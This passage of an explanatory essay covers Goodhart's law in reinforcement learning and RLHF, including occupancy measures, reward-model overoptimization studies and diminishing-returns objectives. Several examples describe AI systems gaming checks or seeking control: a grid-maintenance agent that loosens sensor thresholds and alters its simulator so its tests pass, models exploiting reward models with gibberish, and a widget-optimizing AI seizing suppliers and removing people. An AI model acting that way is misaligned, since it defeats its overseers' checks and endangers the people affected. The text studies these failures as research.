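The standard model of an agent that acts over many steps is the Markov decision process. It has a list of states, a list of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, a reward for each action in each state, and a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose a thermostat checks every hour whether a room is cold, mild or hot. Heating moves the room up one level, cooling moves it down one, and doing nothing leaves it unchanged. The thermostat gets a reward of 1 each time it finds the room mild, and γ is 0.9, so each hour's reward counts nine tenths as much as the previous hour's.

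A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The total reward is a complicated function of these probabilities, because early choices affect which states come later. It is a simpler function of the policy's occupancy measure η(s, a), which is the expected number of times the agent takes action a in state s, with later times discounted. The total reward is the sum of η(s, a) × R(s, a) over all states and actions, where R is the reward.

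Suppose the room starts cold, and the thermostat heats a cold room, cools a hot one and leaves a mild one alone. It heats a cold room once, so the number for heating a cold room is 1. It then leaves a mild room alone forever, so the number for leaving a mild room alone is 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9. The other seven numbers are 0, and the total reward is 9.

The occupancy numbers have to balance. For every state s′,

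Σₐ η(s′, a) = μ(s′) + γ Σₛ,ₐ η(s, a) τ(s, a, s′),

where μ(s′) is the probability of starting in s′ and τ(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′. The left side counts visits to a state, and the right side counts starts and arrivals. For the mild room, 9 = 0 + 0.9 × (1 + 9).

Any non-negative numbers that satisfy these equations correspond to some policy. That policy's probability of taking an action in a state is the action's number divided by the total for that state. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) explains that finding the best policy therefore means maximizing a linear function over a flat-sided shape.

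The rule that limited the baker's products also applies to the thermostat's vertices. The thermostat has nine variables and three equations, one per state, so at most three variables can be above zero at a vertex. Every state the room visits must have at least one action, so a vertex has exactly one action in each visited state. That makes it a deterministic policy, meaning one without randomness. If the room never reaches a state, that state has no action and its equation drops out. With finitely many states and actions, at least one best policy is always deterministic.

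If the thermostat's owner also limits the total amount of heating, this constraint adds a fourth equation, and the best policy may have to choose at random between two actions in one state.

### A corner policy can keep the room mild

A policy at a vertex takes each action with a probability of either 0% or 100%, but the actions themselves can be moderate. The thermostat's policy is at a vertex, and it keeps the room at the middle temperature. A thermostat that acted at random would make the room cold or hot far more often.

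This is also true of variables that aren't part of the reward. Suppose the factory's manager sets the machine's speed each morning to a whole number from 0 to 5, and the reward is the day's output. The best policy is to choose speed 3 every day. This policy is deterministic, and it keeps the speed in the middle of its range even though speed isn't part of the reward.

So we learn nothing new about Russell's claim from the vertex theorem here. A deterministic policy pushes an ignored variable to a limit only if this allows more reward.

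### A bonus for randomness

Many reinforcement learning algorithms, including the soft actor-critic algorithm in Shamass's experiment, add a bonus for randomness to the reward. They measure randomness by entropy, which for two actions with probabilities p and 1 − p is

H = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p).

Entropy is zero when the agent always takes the same action, and highest when the two actions are equally likely. A number called the temperature sets the size of the bonus.

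Suppose one action has a reward of 1, the other has a reward of 0.9, and the temperature is 0.1. The agent maximizes

p + 0.9(1 − p) + 0.1 × H.

Raising p gains reward at a rate of 0.1 and loses bonus at a rate of 0.1 × log(p/(1 − p)). These rates are equal when log(p/(1 − p)) = 1, which gives p ≈ 0.73. So the agent takes the better action about 73% of the time, whereas without the bonus it would always take it.

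This is an interior solution. An entropy bonus always gives one, because the extra bonus for slightly raising a probability grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. But the solution can be very close to the corner. If the second action's reward is 0, the agent takes the first one 99.995% of the time. Lowering the temperature to 0.01 in the original example has the same effect. The bonus makes much difference only when the gap between the actions' rewards is not much larger than the temperature.

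An entropy bonus also doesn't necessarily make an agent more cautious. If the second action is dangerous, an agent without the bonus never takes it, while an agent with the bonus takes it 27% of the time. The bonus favours whatever kind of action is most numerous, so if there are 1,000 different actions with a reward of 0.9, an agent with the bonus picks the best action only 0.27% of the time.

### Why a proxy reward can help and then hurt

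Goodhart's law is the observation that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. Karwowski and colleagues use the shape of the set of policies to explain why this happens in reinforcement learning.

Suppose a website leads with one of three kinds of post each day. It maximizes clicks, but what matters is the value to readers.

| Post | Clicks (proxy) | Value to readers (true reward) |
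|---|---|---|
| Quarrel | 1 | 0.2 |
| Puzzle | 0.8 | 1 |
| Notice | 0 | 0 |

One day's choice doesn't affect the next, so there is only one state, and a policy is the share of days given to each kind of post. The site starts with equal shares and changes them in the direction that raises clicks fastest. The average post gets 0.6 clicks, and each share changes in proportion to the difference between that kind of post's clicks and the average. The differences are 0.4 for quarrels, 0.2 for puzzles and −0.6 for notices. Once the share of notices reaches zero, the site can get more clicks only by replacing puzzles with quarrels.

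| Stage | Quarrels | Puzzles | Notices | Clicks | Value to readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Notices run out | 56% | 44% | 0% | 0.91 | 0.56 |
| End | 100% | 0% | 0% | 1.00 | 0.20 |

The value to readers rises until the site reaches the boundary of the set of policies, and falls as the site slides along it.

Karwowski and colleagues measure the error in a proxy as an angle. They treat each reward function as a vector, remove the part that no policy can affect (here, the average over the three posts), and measure the angle between the remaining parts of the proxy and the true reward. An angle of zero means that the two reward functions rank all policies in the same order. For the website, the angle is 60 degrees.

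If the angle is below 90 degrees and the agent starts away from the boundary, the first stretch of its path always raises the true reward. Each time the path meets a new part of the boundary, it has to turn, and the new direction may lower the true reward. Karwowski and colleagues prove that each stretch gains no more proxy reward per unit of distance than the one before, so the path turns further from its starting direction. They conclude that the true reward becomes more likely to fall as optimization continues.

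A fall isn't inevitable, since the last stretch would help readers too if they valued quarrels at 1.2. The problem is that the site goes to the wrong corner. The best policy for readers, leading with a puzzle every day, is also a vertex.

### How often does the true reward fall?

Karwowski and colleagues tested this in small simulated worlds. Some were grids that an agent crosses square by square, and some of these had a cliff the agent could fall off. Others were branching trees or randomly connected networks of up to 512 states. The researchers drew two reward functions at random, used one as the true reward, and mixed the two in different proportions to make ten proxies, which ranged from nearly perfect to nearly unrelated to the true reward.

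They controlled the strength of optimization through the temperature of an entropy bonus or a similar rule for choosing actions at random. A high temperature gives almost random behaviour, and a temperature near zero gives the best policy for the proxy. On the website, lowering the temperature to 0.5 would raise the value to readers from 0.40 to about 0.48, and lowering it further would reduce that value to 0.20.

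Across 30,400 results, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3%, counting every fall, however small. In further tests on random networks, Karwowski and colleagues measured the size of the fall on a scale where the worst policy scores 0 and the best scores 1. The average falls, including cases with no fall, were at most about 0.03. Falls were larger when the proxy was further from the true reward, and slightly larger when the agent gave more weight to the future. The number of states made no clear difference.

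Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher who has proved theorems about when optimal policies seek power, liked this way of looking at policies but called the random choice of reward functions extremely dubious. Two random vectors with many components are almost always nearly at right angles, so conflict between them is normal. But designers don't choose proxies at random. For example, the website maximizes clicks because clicks seem related to what readers want.

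The mixing partly answers this objection, since it produced proxies at many angles. But real proxies may fail more systematically than random ones, as clicks do with quarrels. The 19.3% figure is good evidence that falls aren't rare, but it isn't an estimate of how often they happen in real systems. Turner also doubted that training a language model by reinforcement learning resembles a steepest climb through the set of policies, as the geometric explanation assumes.

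### Stopping early

If the designer knows that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ, the agent can stop before any fall. Karwowski and colleagues' rule is to stop as soon as

(gain in proxy reward) / (distance moved) < sin θ × (fastest possible gain per unit of distance).

For the website, θ is 60 degrees and sin θ is 0.87. The first stretch gains clicks at the fastest possible rate, so the site continues. The second stretch gains them at only 19% of that rate, so the site stops when the notices run out, which is the best point on its path.

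The rule has to be safe for every true reward within the angle, so it often stops too soon. If readers wanted exactly what they click on, stopping there would give them 9% less than the maximum value. The site could safely continue to the end only if it knew the angle was below about 11 degrees.

The rule prevented every fall in the experiments, but the agents lost on average between 10% and 44% of the true reward, depending on the type of environment. Even where there was a fall to prevent, stopping gave more true reward on average than continuing only if the fall was larger than about a fifth of the distance between the worst and best policies, according to a line that Karwowski and colleagues fitted to the results. They recommend the method where avoiding a fall is essential.

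### Staying close to a known policy

The rule also needs a good estimate of the angle, and past data may not provide one. Suppose the website has never led with a quarrel. In its records, which cover only puzzles and notices, posts with more clicks are always the ones readers value more. The angle is 60 degrees only because of quarrels, which aren't in the records.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking relative to a base policy under which the proxy and the true reward are correlated. Reward hacking happens when optimizing the proxy breaks this correlation and leaves the true reward lower than under the base policy. This happened in every environment tested. Penalizing the agent for moving its occupancy measure away from that of the base policy could prevent reward hacking while still allowing training to improve on the base policy.

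Suppose the website's base policy is half puzzles and half notices, which has a value of 0.5. Optimizing clicks alone would lower the value to 0.2. Some measures of distance between policies are infinite if the new policy does anything the old one never did. With a penalty based on such a measure, the site would never show quarrels. If the penalty was weak, it would show mostly puzzles, and its readers would be better off. But it would never find a new kind of post that readers liked even more.

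*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) extends planning for the worst data to agents that act over many steps. It trains the agent against a worst-case reward constructed from an estimate of the agent's occupancy measure.

### Catastrophe without scarce resources

In the website example, you can see what goes wrong, because quarrels replace puzzles. Marklund and colleagues, who give a bound on how much information a safe objective needs, use a model without resources, attributes or lower limits. In it, an agent knows its environment and picks the policy whose outcome scores highest on the proxy.

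They set the threshold for catastrophe between the result of maximizing a random objective and the result of the best uninformed policy, which is chosen without knowing anything about the world or what people want. So an agent is catastrophic by this definition only if it does worse than that policy.

Their example is an agent that maintains the software for a power grid and is rewarded for few outages and for passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. It then alters the simulator so that the software still passes the tests, and the grid is at risk of a huge blackout. An agent acting at random would be unlikely to get a single software change accepted.

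The factor 1/p in the bound, where p is the highest chance of bringing about any particular outcome, is roughly the number of safe outcomes the designer has to describe. If each has a one-in-a-million chance of being reachable, the agent would go through about a million on average before finding one it can reach.

### What the bound assumes

The model assumes that the values of different outcomes are unrelated, that knowing which outcomes are possible gives no clue about which are good, and that the designer fixes the proxy before the agent learns about its environment.

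The bound also depends on a less obvious assumption about ties. If several policies score equally well on the proxy, the agent chooses among them by the position of their outcomes on a fixed list, which has nothing to do with what people want. Suppose the proxy gives every outcome the same score, so that every policy ties. An agent that did nothing whenever it was indifferent would be safe in a setting where inaction is safe, and the bound would be false. The assumption rules out this kind of agent. When a proxy has many ties, then, part of the danger comes from how the agent breaks them, as with the factory's waste water.

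Marklund and colleagues write that their results apply to any objective that modern AI development produces. But they acknowledge that developers often stop training early and deploy systems that no longer learn, and that these systems don't explicitly optimize such an objective while in use. They leave open whether the systems behave as if they did.

### Limited capability

Marklund and colleagues also prove that an agent of limited capability can do better than an ignorant one, even if its proxy contains very little information. The limited agent starts from a mixture of the best uninformed policies, and its probability of using each one is proportional to

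(starting probability) × exp(λ × proxy reward).

The number λ sets the strength of optimization and works like an inverse temperature. The agent stays close to a chosen starting point, whereas an entropy bonus would push it to spread its choices evenly.

Suppose the starting mixture uses a safe policy 99.9% of the time and a harmful one 0.1% of the time, and the proxy wrongly scores the harmful policy at 1 and the safe one at 0.9. The agent then uses the harmful policy 0.27% of the time with λ = 10 and 96% of the time with λ = 100.

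According to the theorem, for any amount of information above zero, there is a proxy with at most that much information, and a λ, for which the agent beats the best uninformed policy. This requires that some of the best uninformed policies can turn out better than others. The proof uses a proxy that combines a weak copy of the true reward with much stronger random noise. Optimizing slightly for this proxy helps on average.

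Marklund and colleagues say that the right limits on capability lead to valuable outcomes, but the improvement the theorem proves could be tiny. The theorem also doesn't show how to find a good λ, or how far one can raise it before the agent does harm.

### Two routes to a bad outcome

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, the ignored attributes predictably fall because they use resources that could raise the proxy. In the model of Marklund and colleagues, the harm has no predictable direction. The agent brings about whichever possible outcome the proxy ranks highest, and this outcome is probably bad because most outcomes are bad.

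Nothing in that outcome has to be extreme. A phone number made up of fours and fives has only middling digits, but it is almost certainly the wrong number. Keeping every variable away from its limits would not make this kind of agent safe.

The remedies differ too. Even a rough weight on each missing attribute can limit the loss when resources are the problem, but the designer needs far more information when good outcomes are rare and unrelated. Marklund and colleagues suggest limiting what the agent can do, or letting it keep learning what people want while it works, so that the designer doesn't have to supply everything at the start.

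Their power-grid example is closer to the first route, although no resource is scarce. Each time the agent loosens a sensor's threshold, it prevents a few more shutdowns, so it has a reason to loosen the threshold again.

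## Where does a learned reward function reach its maximum?

Most of the objectives discussed so far, such as trays of bread or clicks, were specified by hand, but developers of language models usually have a neural network learn the objective from examples. People pick the better of two answers, and the developers train the network, called a reward model, to give that answer a higher score. They then train the language model to produce answers with high scores. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

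The reward model is a proxy objective, and nobody has checked its scores for answers unlike the ones people compared. Where it scores highest therefore depends on how the network behaves on inputs outside its training data.

### A network with three units

Many networks consist of rectified linear units, or ReLUs. Each unit computes relu(z) = max(0, z), so it passes on positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Its graph is straight except for a single bend at z = 0. A network combines many units, so its output is linear on each of many regions and bends only where those regions meet.

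Suppose a reward model scores answers by length alone, where x is the length in hundreds of words:

r(x) = relu(x) − 2 relu(x − 1) + 1.5 relu(x − 2)

| Length in words | Units above zero | Change in score per extra 100 words | Score at the end of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 100 | First | +1 | 1 |
| 100 to 200 | First and second | −1 | 0 |
| 200 to 1,000 | All three | +0.5 | 4 |

If the training answers had at most 200 words, the highest-scoring length in the data is 100 words, with a score of 1. But any answer over 400 words scores higher, so an optimizer that can write up to 1,000 words will write 1,000, for a score of 4. This is a corner solution, but it occurs because the objective scores long answers incorrectly, not because it ignores length.

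The third unit outputs zero for every answer of 200 words or fewer, so its weight could be 1.5, 0.5 or 0 without changing the fit to the training data. With any weight up to 1, the reward would be highest at 100 words. Gradient descent doesn't change a weight that has no effect on the loss, so the weight's starting value determines whether the maximum is at 100 words or 1,000.

Larger ReLU networks also become linear along any ray from the origin beyond some point, as *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves. The network has a finite number of linear regions, and each is convex, so a ray that leaves one can't return to it and must eventually stay in a single region. If the slope there is positive, the score grows without limit, and the best point on the ray is at the edge of what the optimizer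 can reach. A network with many inputs has many such rays, and a positive slope on one of them is enough to make the score unbounded.

If the score eventually falls in every direction, the maximum is at a bend between regions, such as the one at 100 words. The linear programming theorem applies to each region separately, and the bend is a vertex in that theorem's sense, but 100 words isn't an extreme length.

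### What trained networks do

The three-unit network shows only what is possible. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, trained ReLU networks on various curved functions and fitted straight lines to their predictions outside the range of the data. The lines explained more than 99% of the variation every time, so the predictions became almost linear immediately outside that range. The networks therefore got quadratic, cosine and square-root functions wrong there. They could extend a linear function correctly if the training data covered every direction.

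In small experiments in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025), ordinary ReLU networks typically continued whatever trend they had at the edge of the data. The three-unit network is unusual by that standard, since its score is falling at 200 words and then starts to rise. A trained network's score would more likely have kept falling.

The more likely failure is that the data stop at a length where the score is still rising. If people had compared only answers of up to 80 words and had always preferred the longer one, a network that continued the trend would give a 1,000-word answer a score of 10. The highest-scoring answer would again be the longest one possible. Comparisons that included answers long enough to make readers lose patience would prevent this.

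Hein and colleagues tested image classifiers, whose confidence depends on the differences between the scores for each class. They multiplied every pixel in images of random noise by a growing factor until the network's confidence in some class reached 99.9%. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits, 28 for one trained on house numbers, and 8 and 10 for networks trained on two collections of photographs.

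Most of these images were impossible, because real pixels can't be brighter than white. But when Hein and colleagues moved the pixels back into the allowed range, the networks were still more than 95% confident about at least 98.7% of the images. Training the networks to be unsure about noise cut that share to 50% for house numbers and to less than 4% for the others.

### Over-optimizing a reward model

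Testing whether a language model's answers improve as their proxy scores rise requires a true reward for comparison. Because human judgments are expensive, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and Gao and colleagues trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of them. They then optimized a language model against each smaller model and tracked the gold score.

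"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" tests reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. With both methods, the gold score, which stood in for human judgment, rose at first and then fell while the proxy score kept rising.

Gao and colleagues measured the amount of optimization by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the optimized model and the starting model. This is the natural logarithm of how many times more likely the optimized model is to give an answer than the starting model, averaged over the optimized model's answers. If the optimized model always gives an answer that the starting model gave once in 1,000 tries, the KL divergence is log 1,000, or about 6.9.

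If d is the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fit the change in gold score:

best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. In the first formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting value at d = α/β, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. In the second, the score returns to its starting value at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from experiments with n up to 1,000, then tested it beyond that range, with n up to 60,000.

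Larger reward models had a smaller β, which delays the fall. More data also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. The size of the language model made little difference, as models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

Gao and colleagues think the fall happens mainly because optimization leads to answers unlike those in the training data. They give the example of a reward model that learns that longer answers are better and keeps rewarding length after it has stopped helping. In other experiments, they had seen optimized models write very long answers when people would have preferred short ones.

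This is good evidence that optimizing a learned reward too far makes answers worse, at least by the gold model's standard. It is weaker evidence that any feature of the answers goes to an extreme, because a falling gold score doesn't show which features changed, or by how much. The gold model is also a neural network, so the experiment can't detect mistakes that the gold model shares with the small models, or cases in which people's choices don't reflect what they want.

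### Newer reward models

The same pattern occurs in training methods that use the comparisons directly, with no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score. Smaller models extrapolated more strongly from simple features such as length. Correcting for length did not stop the over-optimization and may have made it worse.

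Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, updated Gao's design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They sampled 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts and paired them up, which gave 300,000 comparisons in the largest dataset. With M comparisons and a limit K on the KL divergence, the gain in gold score was roughly proportional to

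√min(log M, K)

This formula accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation. It implies that the limit on KL divergence should grow with the logarithm of the amount of data. A lower limit would waste some of the data, and a higher one risks over-optimization. The formula also implies that going from 10,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the best available gain by only about 17%.

Current reward models can still give high scores to bad answers. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes one that accidentally learned to reward answers containing apologies. Some reward models score each step of reasoning. In *Reward Under Attack* (2026), language models trained on such scores got nearly perfect marks while their accuracy stagnated. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) describes a search that found meaningless text that the top reward model on a standard benchmark almost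 always scored above GPT-5's reference answers.

One remedy is to average several reward models, but *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) cites earlier findings that models with the same pretraining tend to make the same mistakes. Another is to collect new comparisons as the language model changes and retrain the reward model on them. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that this slows over-optimization, but each round helps less than the one before.

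### Why text may be different

The argument about rays requires inputs that can grow without limit. Text can't, because a language model picks each word or word fragment from a fixed list and developers limit the length. The number of possible answers is therefore finite, and at least one of them has the highest score. But *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) puts that number above 10²⁰⁰⁰, so nobody can search all the answers for strange ones with high scores. An optimizer can also still push length to its limit.

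Language models also contain normalization layers, which keep large inputs from producing ever larger signals. Ziomek and colleagues prove that in an infinitely wide ReLU network trained to convergence, a single such layer keeps the expected output within a finite bound, however far the input is from the data. Without one, some training sets lead to unlimited outputs. Their experiments on small networks matched the theory, and the outputs of networks with a normalization layer soon levelled off outside the data. The guarantee depends on how gradient descent trains the network, because for some datasets, other networks with normalization fit equally well but have unlimited outputs.

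A bounded score can still favor an extreme answer. If the score for length rises towards a ceiling without reaching it, the longest answer scores highest. Its advantage over other long answers would be tiny, so even a slight penalty for length elsewhere in the reward would outweigh it.

Developers can also cap the scores. If they capped the three-unit network at 1, an answer of 100 words would tie with every answer of 400 words or more, and the choice among them would depend on the algorithm. Capping can also remove important information. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent that would have no reason to avoid huge losses if its reward had a floor.

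### Penalizing drift

RLHF usually includes a penalty of β times the KL divergence from the starting model, where β is unrelated to the one in Gao's formulas. The best model under this penalty gives each answer a probability proportional to the starting model's probability times exp(score/β). The limited agent of Marklund and colleagues chooses policies in the same way. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generators, uses this formula to explain how errors in the reward affect the trained model.

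Suppose the starting model's answers have between 0 and 1,000 words, and each extra 100 words makes an answer about 2.7 times less likely. About 0.008% of its answers have more than 900 words. Training it against the three-unit network raises this share to 0.2% with β = 1 and to 62% with β = 0.25. Beyond 200 words, each extra 100 words raises the score by a constant amount and lowers the starting probability by a constant factor. The penalty strength β determines which effect is larger, and when it is below 0.5, longer answers in that range become more likely than shorter ones.

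In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), language models trained on an ordinary reward model did much better with a KL penalty than without one. Those trained on a reward model that had been retrained to give cautious scores didn't need the penalty. Gao and colleagues found that in their setup the penalty worked like early stopping, since the gold score depended only on the KL divergence that training reached.

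### How rare are the large errors?

In the length example, a strong enough penalty works because long answers become exponentially rarer. If the chance of a very high score falls more slowly than any exponential, the scores are heavy-tailed, and no value of β is large enough unless something else limits the scores. Kwa and colleagues prove that, with heavy-tailed scores, the language model can get an average score as high as you like with a KL divergence as close to zero as you like.

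Suppose most answers score about 0, but one meaningless answer has a mistaken score of t. Training makes the model give that answer with probability 10/t, which raises the average score by 10. The table compares the KL divergence for two starting models that give the meaningless answer at different rates.

| Mistaken score, t | Share of answers after training | KL divergence if the starting probability was 1/t³ | KL divergence if the starting probability was e⁻ᵗ |
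|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

In the heavy-tailed case, the KL divergence goes to zero as t grows. The final model gives its old answers 99.999% of the time, so people gain almost nothing from the higher reward. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, although the final model is no worse than the starting one. In the light-tailed case, the same gain in average score always requires a KL divergence of about 10. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that, for some heavy-tailed scores, replacing KL divergence with the Rényi divergence, a different measure of drift, keeps the reward from inflating without limit.

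Kwa and colleagues found that scores from two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, appeared to be light-tailed. For the larger model, scores for 16,000 texts written by a language model roughly followed a bell curve. The evidence from random strings of words was less clear. They also searched for text with an unusually high score. The language model was so unlikely to write the best text they found that giving it 1% of the time would have meant a KL divergence of more than 13, while raising the average score by about 0.02. The gibberish in the later study would defeat a KL penalty only if the starting model had some realistic chance of writing it.

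But light tails don't account for what Gao and colleagues saw. Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors are light-tailed and unrelated to an answer's true value, weakening the penalty should keep improving the answers. In Gao's experiments, the gold score fell. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors and true value are related. In their example, the reward model makes errors only on answers of middling quality. Those answers then get the highest scores, because only their scores can be raised by an error.

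Linear extrapolation can produce this kind of relationship. If readers' satisfaction keeps falling by 1 for every 100 words beyond the first 100, an answer of 1,000 words has a true value of −8, but the three-unit network gives it 4. As answers get longer, the error grows and the true value falls. The error is still light-tailed whenever long answers are exponentially rare, because it grows only in proportion to length. So a reward model can pass a test for heavy tails and still lead to worse answers when the penalty is weak.

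Tails also matter when someone picks the highest-scoring candidates without a penalty. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) models a measure as the true goal plus an independent error. If both follow bell curves, the goal keeps improving as the selected top fraction shrinks, though the measure becomes less informative within the selected group. If the error follows a power law and the goal is bounded, the average goal rises and then drops sharply.

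El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that if a measure has a correlation of 0.9 with the goal and power-law errors, selecting a smaller share than about the top 49% of candidates is counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.99, the limit is 14%, and safely selecting the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. These figures are rough because they leave out a factor that depends on the exact power law and can more than double the limit. When the errors are independent of the goal, the worst result is the same average as with no selection. They also construct a case in which the goal becomes infinitely bad, but it requires the heaviest-tailed errors to occur where the goal is worst.

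*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) concludes from results like these that nobody can locate in advance the point where optimization turns harmful, and calls for a limit on how far developers optimize general-purpose AI. Gao's and Aouad's formulas locate that point quite well for the models they tested. But to fit them, the researchers needed a gold model that could score every answer, and developers who had such a model of what people really want would train on it directly.

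## Do diminishing returns, modest targets and penalties prevent extremes?

Developers who don't have a complete model of what people want can still try to build optimizers that avoid extremes. They can write diminishing returns into the objective, set a modest target, penalize unusual results, or keep the optimizer close to familiar behaviour.

### A robot with two possible goals

Armstrong argues for diminishing returns with the example of a robot on a row of three squares. Each turn it can move one square or stay put. Its owner wants it on either the left square or the right one, but the robot will never find out which. Each turn on the correct square is worth one point. If the robot thinks the left square has a 50.1% chance of being correct, its best policy is to go there and stay forever, even though the right square is only 0.2 percentage points less likely.

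Staying on the left earns an expected 0.501 points a turn, while walking back and forth earns only 0.25, because the robot spends half its time on the middle square. So staying is better, even though it looks like a typical failure. Armstrong points out that even someone who wanted the robot on the right would accept this policy in advance, before knowing which side the robot would think likelier, since an even chance of a point every turn is better than a guaranteed quarter of a point.

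Armstrong thinks people fear extreme results because their values aren't linear. If they were, a universe with twice as much friendship and no fun could be just as good as one with both, which few people believe.

Armstrong then gives the robot slightly diminishing returns. If it has already spent n turns on a square, the next turn there is worth 1/(log n + 1) points if that square is the correct one. The thousandth turn is worth about 0.13. The robot also discounts later turns slightly. Armstrong shows that it now visits both squares infinitely often, whatever probabilities it starts with. The value of staying on the left forever shrinks towards zero, while a trip to the right keeps the same positive value until the robot makes it.

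But visits that happen infinitely often can still be very rare. The robot has no reason to leave the left square as long as its next turn there has a higher expected value than any turn on the right. If it is 90% sure of left, it stays for at least about 3,000 turns before first visiting the right. If it is 99% sure, it stays for more than 10⁴² turns. The protection from diminishing returns therefore depends on how quickly the returns diminish, and Armstrong calls the diminishing returns in this example very weak.

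A good compromise can also keep the robot from an extreme, even with linear values. Suppose another square is worth 0.7 points a turn if the owner wanted left and 0.5 if the owner wanted right. If the robot is 50.1% sure the owner wanted left, this square has an expected value of 0.60 points a turn, so the robot goes there. It would prefer the left square only if it were more than 62.5% sure. But if a square is worth 1.5 points under the more likely goal and −0.1 under the other, the robot goes there and scores lower on the less likely goal than if it had done nothing.

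Armstrong concludes that people needn't unduly fear these results if four conditions hold. The robot must weigh every candidate objective by its probability, the candidates must be on comparable scales, the objective must include any diminishing returns, and the true objective must be among the candidates and not unfairly marked down. The last condition is the hard one to meet, and he says doing so is probably the most important problem in the area. An objective that omits something people care about doesn't meet it.

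### What diminishing returns leave out

Suppose an optimizer divides three units of a resource among s₁, s₂ and s₃, none of which can be negative. People care about all three.

| Objective | s₁ | s₂ | s₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 s₁ + s₂ | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| log s₁ + log s₂ | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| log s₁ + log s₂ + 0.01 log s₃ | 1.49 | 1.49 | 0.015 |
| log s₁ + log s₂ + 0.5 log(1 + s₃) | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| log s₁ + log s₂ + log(1 + s₃) | 1.33 | 1.33 | 0.33 |

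Replacing the linear objective with a concave one raises s₂ from zero to 1.5, but s₃ stays at zero because it isn't in the objective. At the new solution, (1.5, 1.5, 0), the resource has a shadow price of 1/1.5, or about 0.67, so giving any of it to s₃ would lower the objective. Robust optimization also does nothing for variables left out of the objective.

Adding s₃ to the objective can keep it above zero, depending on the shape of the new term. The logarithm of s₃ falls without limit as s₃ approaches zero, so even a weight of 0.01 keeps s₃ above zero, as an entropy bonus does for an agent's probabilities. The function log(1 + s₃) also has diminishing returns, but its slope at zero is 1. With a weight of 0.5, s₃ adds at most 0.5 per unit to the objective, less than the shadow price of 0.67, so the optimum leaves s₃ at zero.

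Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) argues for training AIs to treat resources as having diminishing value, so that they would choose a guaranteed $40 over a 50% chance of $100. If such AIs were misaligned, they might accept a modest payment rather than make a risky attempt to take control.

If the value of money is its square root, the certain $40 is worth 6.3 and the gamble is worth 5. But if the attempt would succeed 90% of the time, the gamble is worth 9, and only a certain payment above $81 would beat it. The defence therefore works best against an AI whose chances of success are poor. It also leaves the AI with a reason to seek more, because each extra dollar still has some value.

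### Hitting a target exactly

An objective with a target seems safer than one that always rewards more. The goals in *When Goodharting is optimal* were open-ended, but Armstrong considers targets in *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, which starts from Russell's sentence. He imagines an AI that can make 10 widgets by conventional methods, 15 by efficient methods, 10,000 by dominating the world's widget industry, and 10⁶⁰ by taking over the universe. The AI has a reason to take over if it wants as many widgets as possible, but if it wants exactly 15, it seems to have no reason to do anything but work efficiently.

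Armstrong's objection is that the world is uncertain. Suppose the target is 100 widgets and the AI minimizes the expected squared miss. For an output v,

expected squared miss = variance of v + (average of v − 100)².

If the target is 100 and output averages 100 with a standard deviation of 5, the expected squared miss is 25. Reducing the standard deviation to 1 cuts it to 1. A plan that averages 103 with a standard deviation of 1 has an expected squared miss of 10, so it also beats the original plan, even though its average is off target. The AI therefore has a reason to push the variance towards zero, which is an extreme value. Armstrong suggests that it might build spare capacity, take control of its suppliers, and remove people who could get in the way.

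Spare resources can still have value to an optimizer with a target. When the factory's customers would buy at most 6 units, the rest of its budget had a shadow price of zero. If the factory also had to guard against random breakdowns, it could spend some of that budget on reliability, and the shadow price would be positive again.

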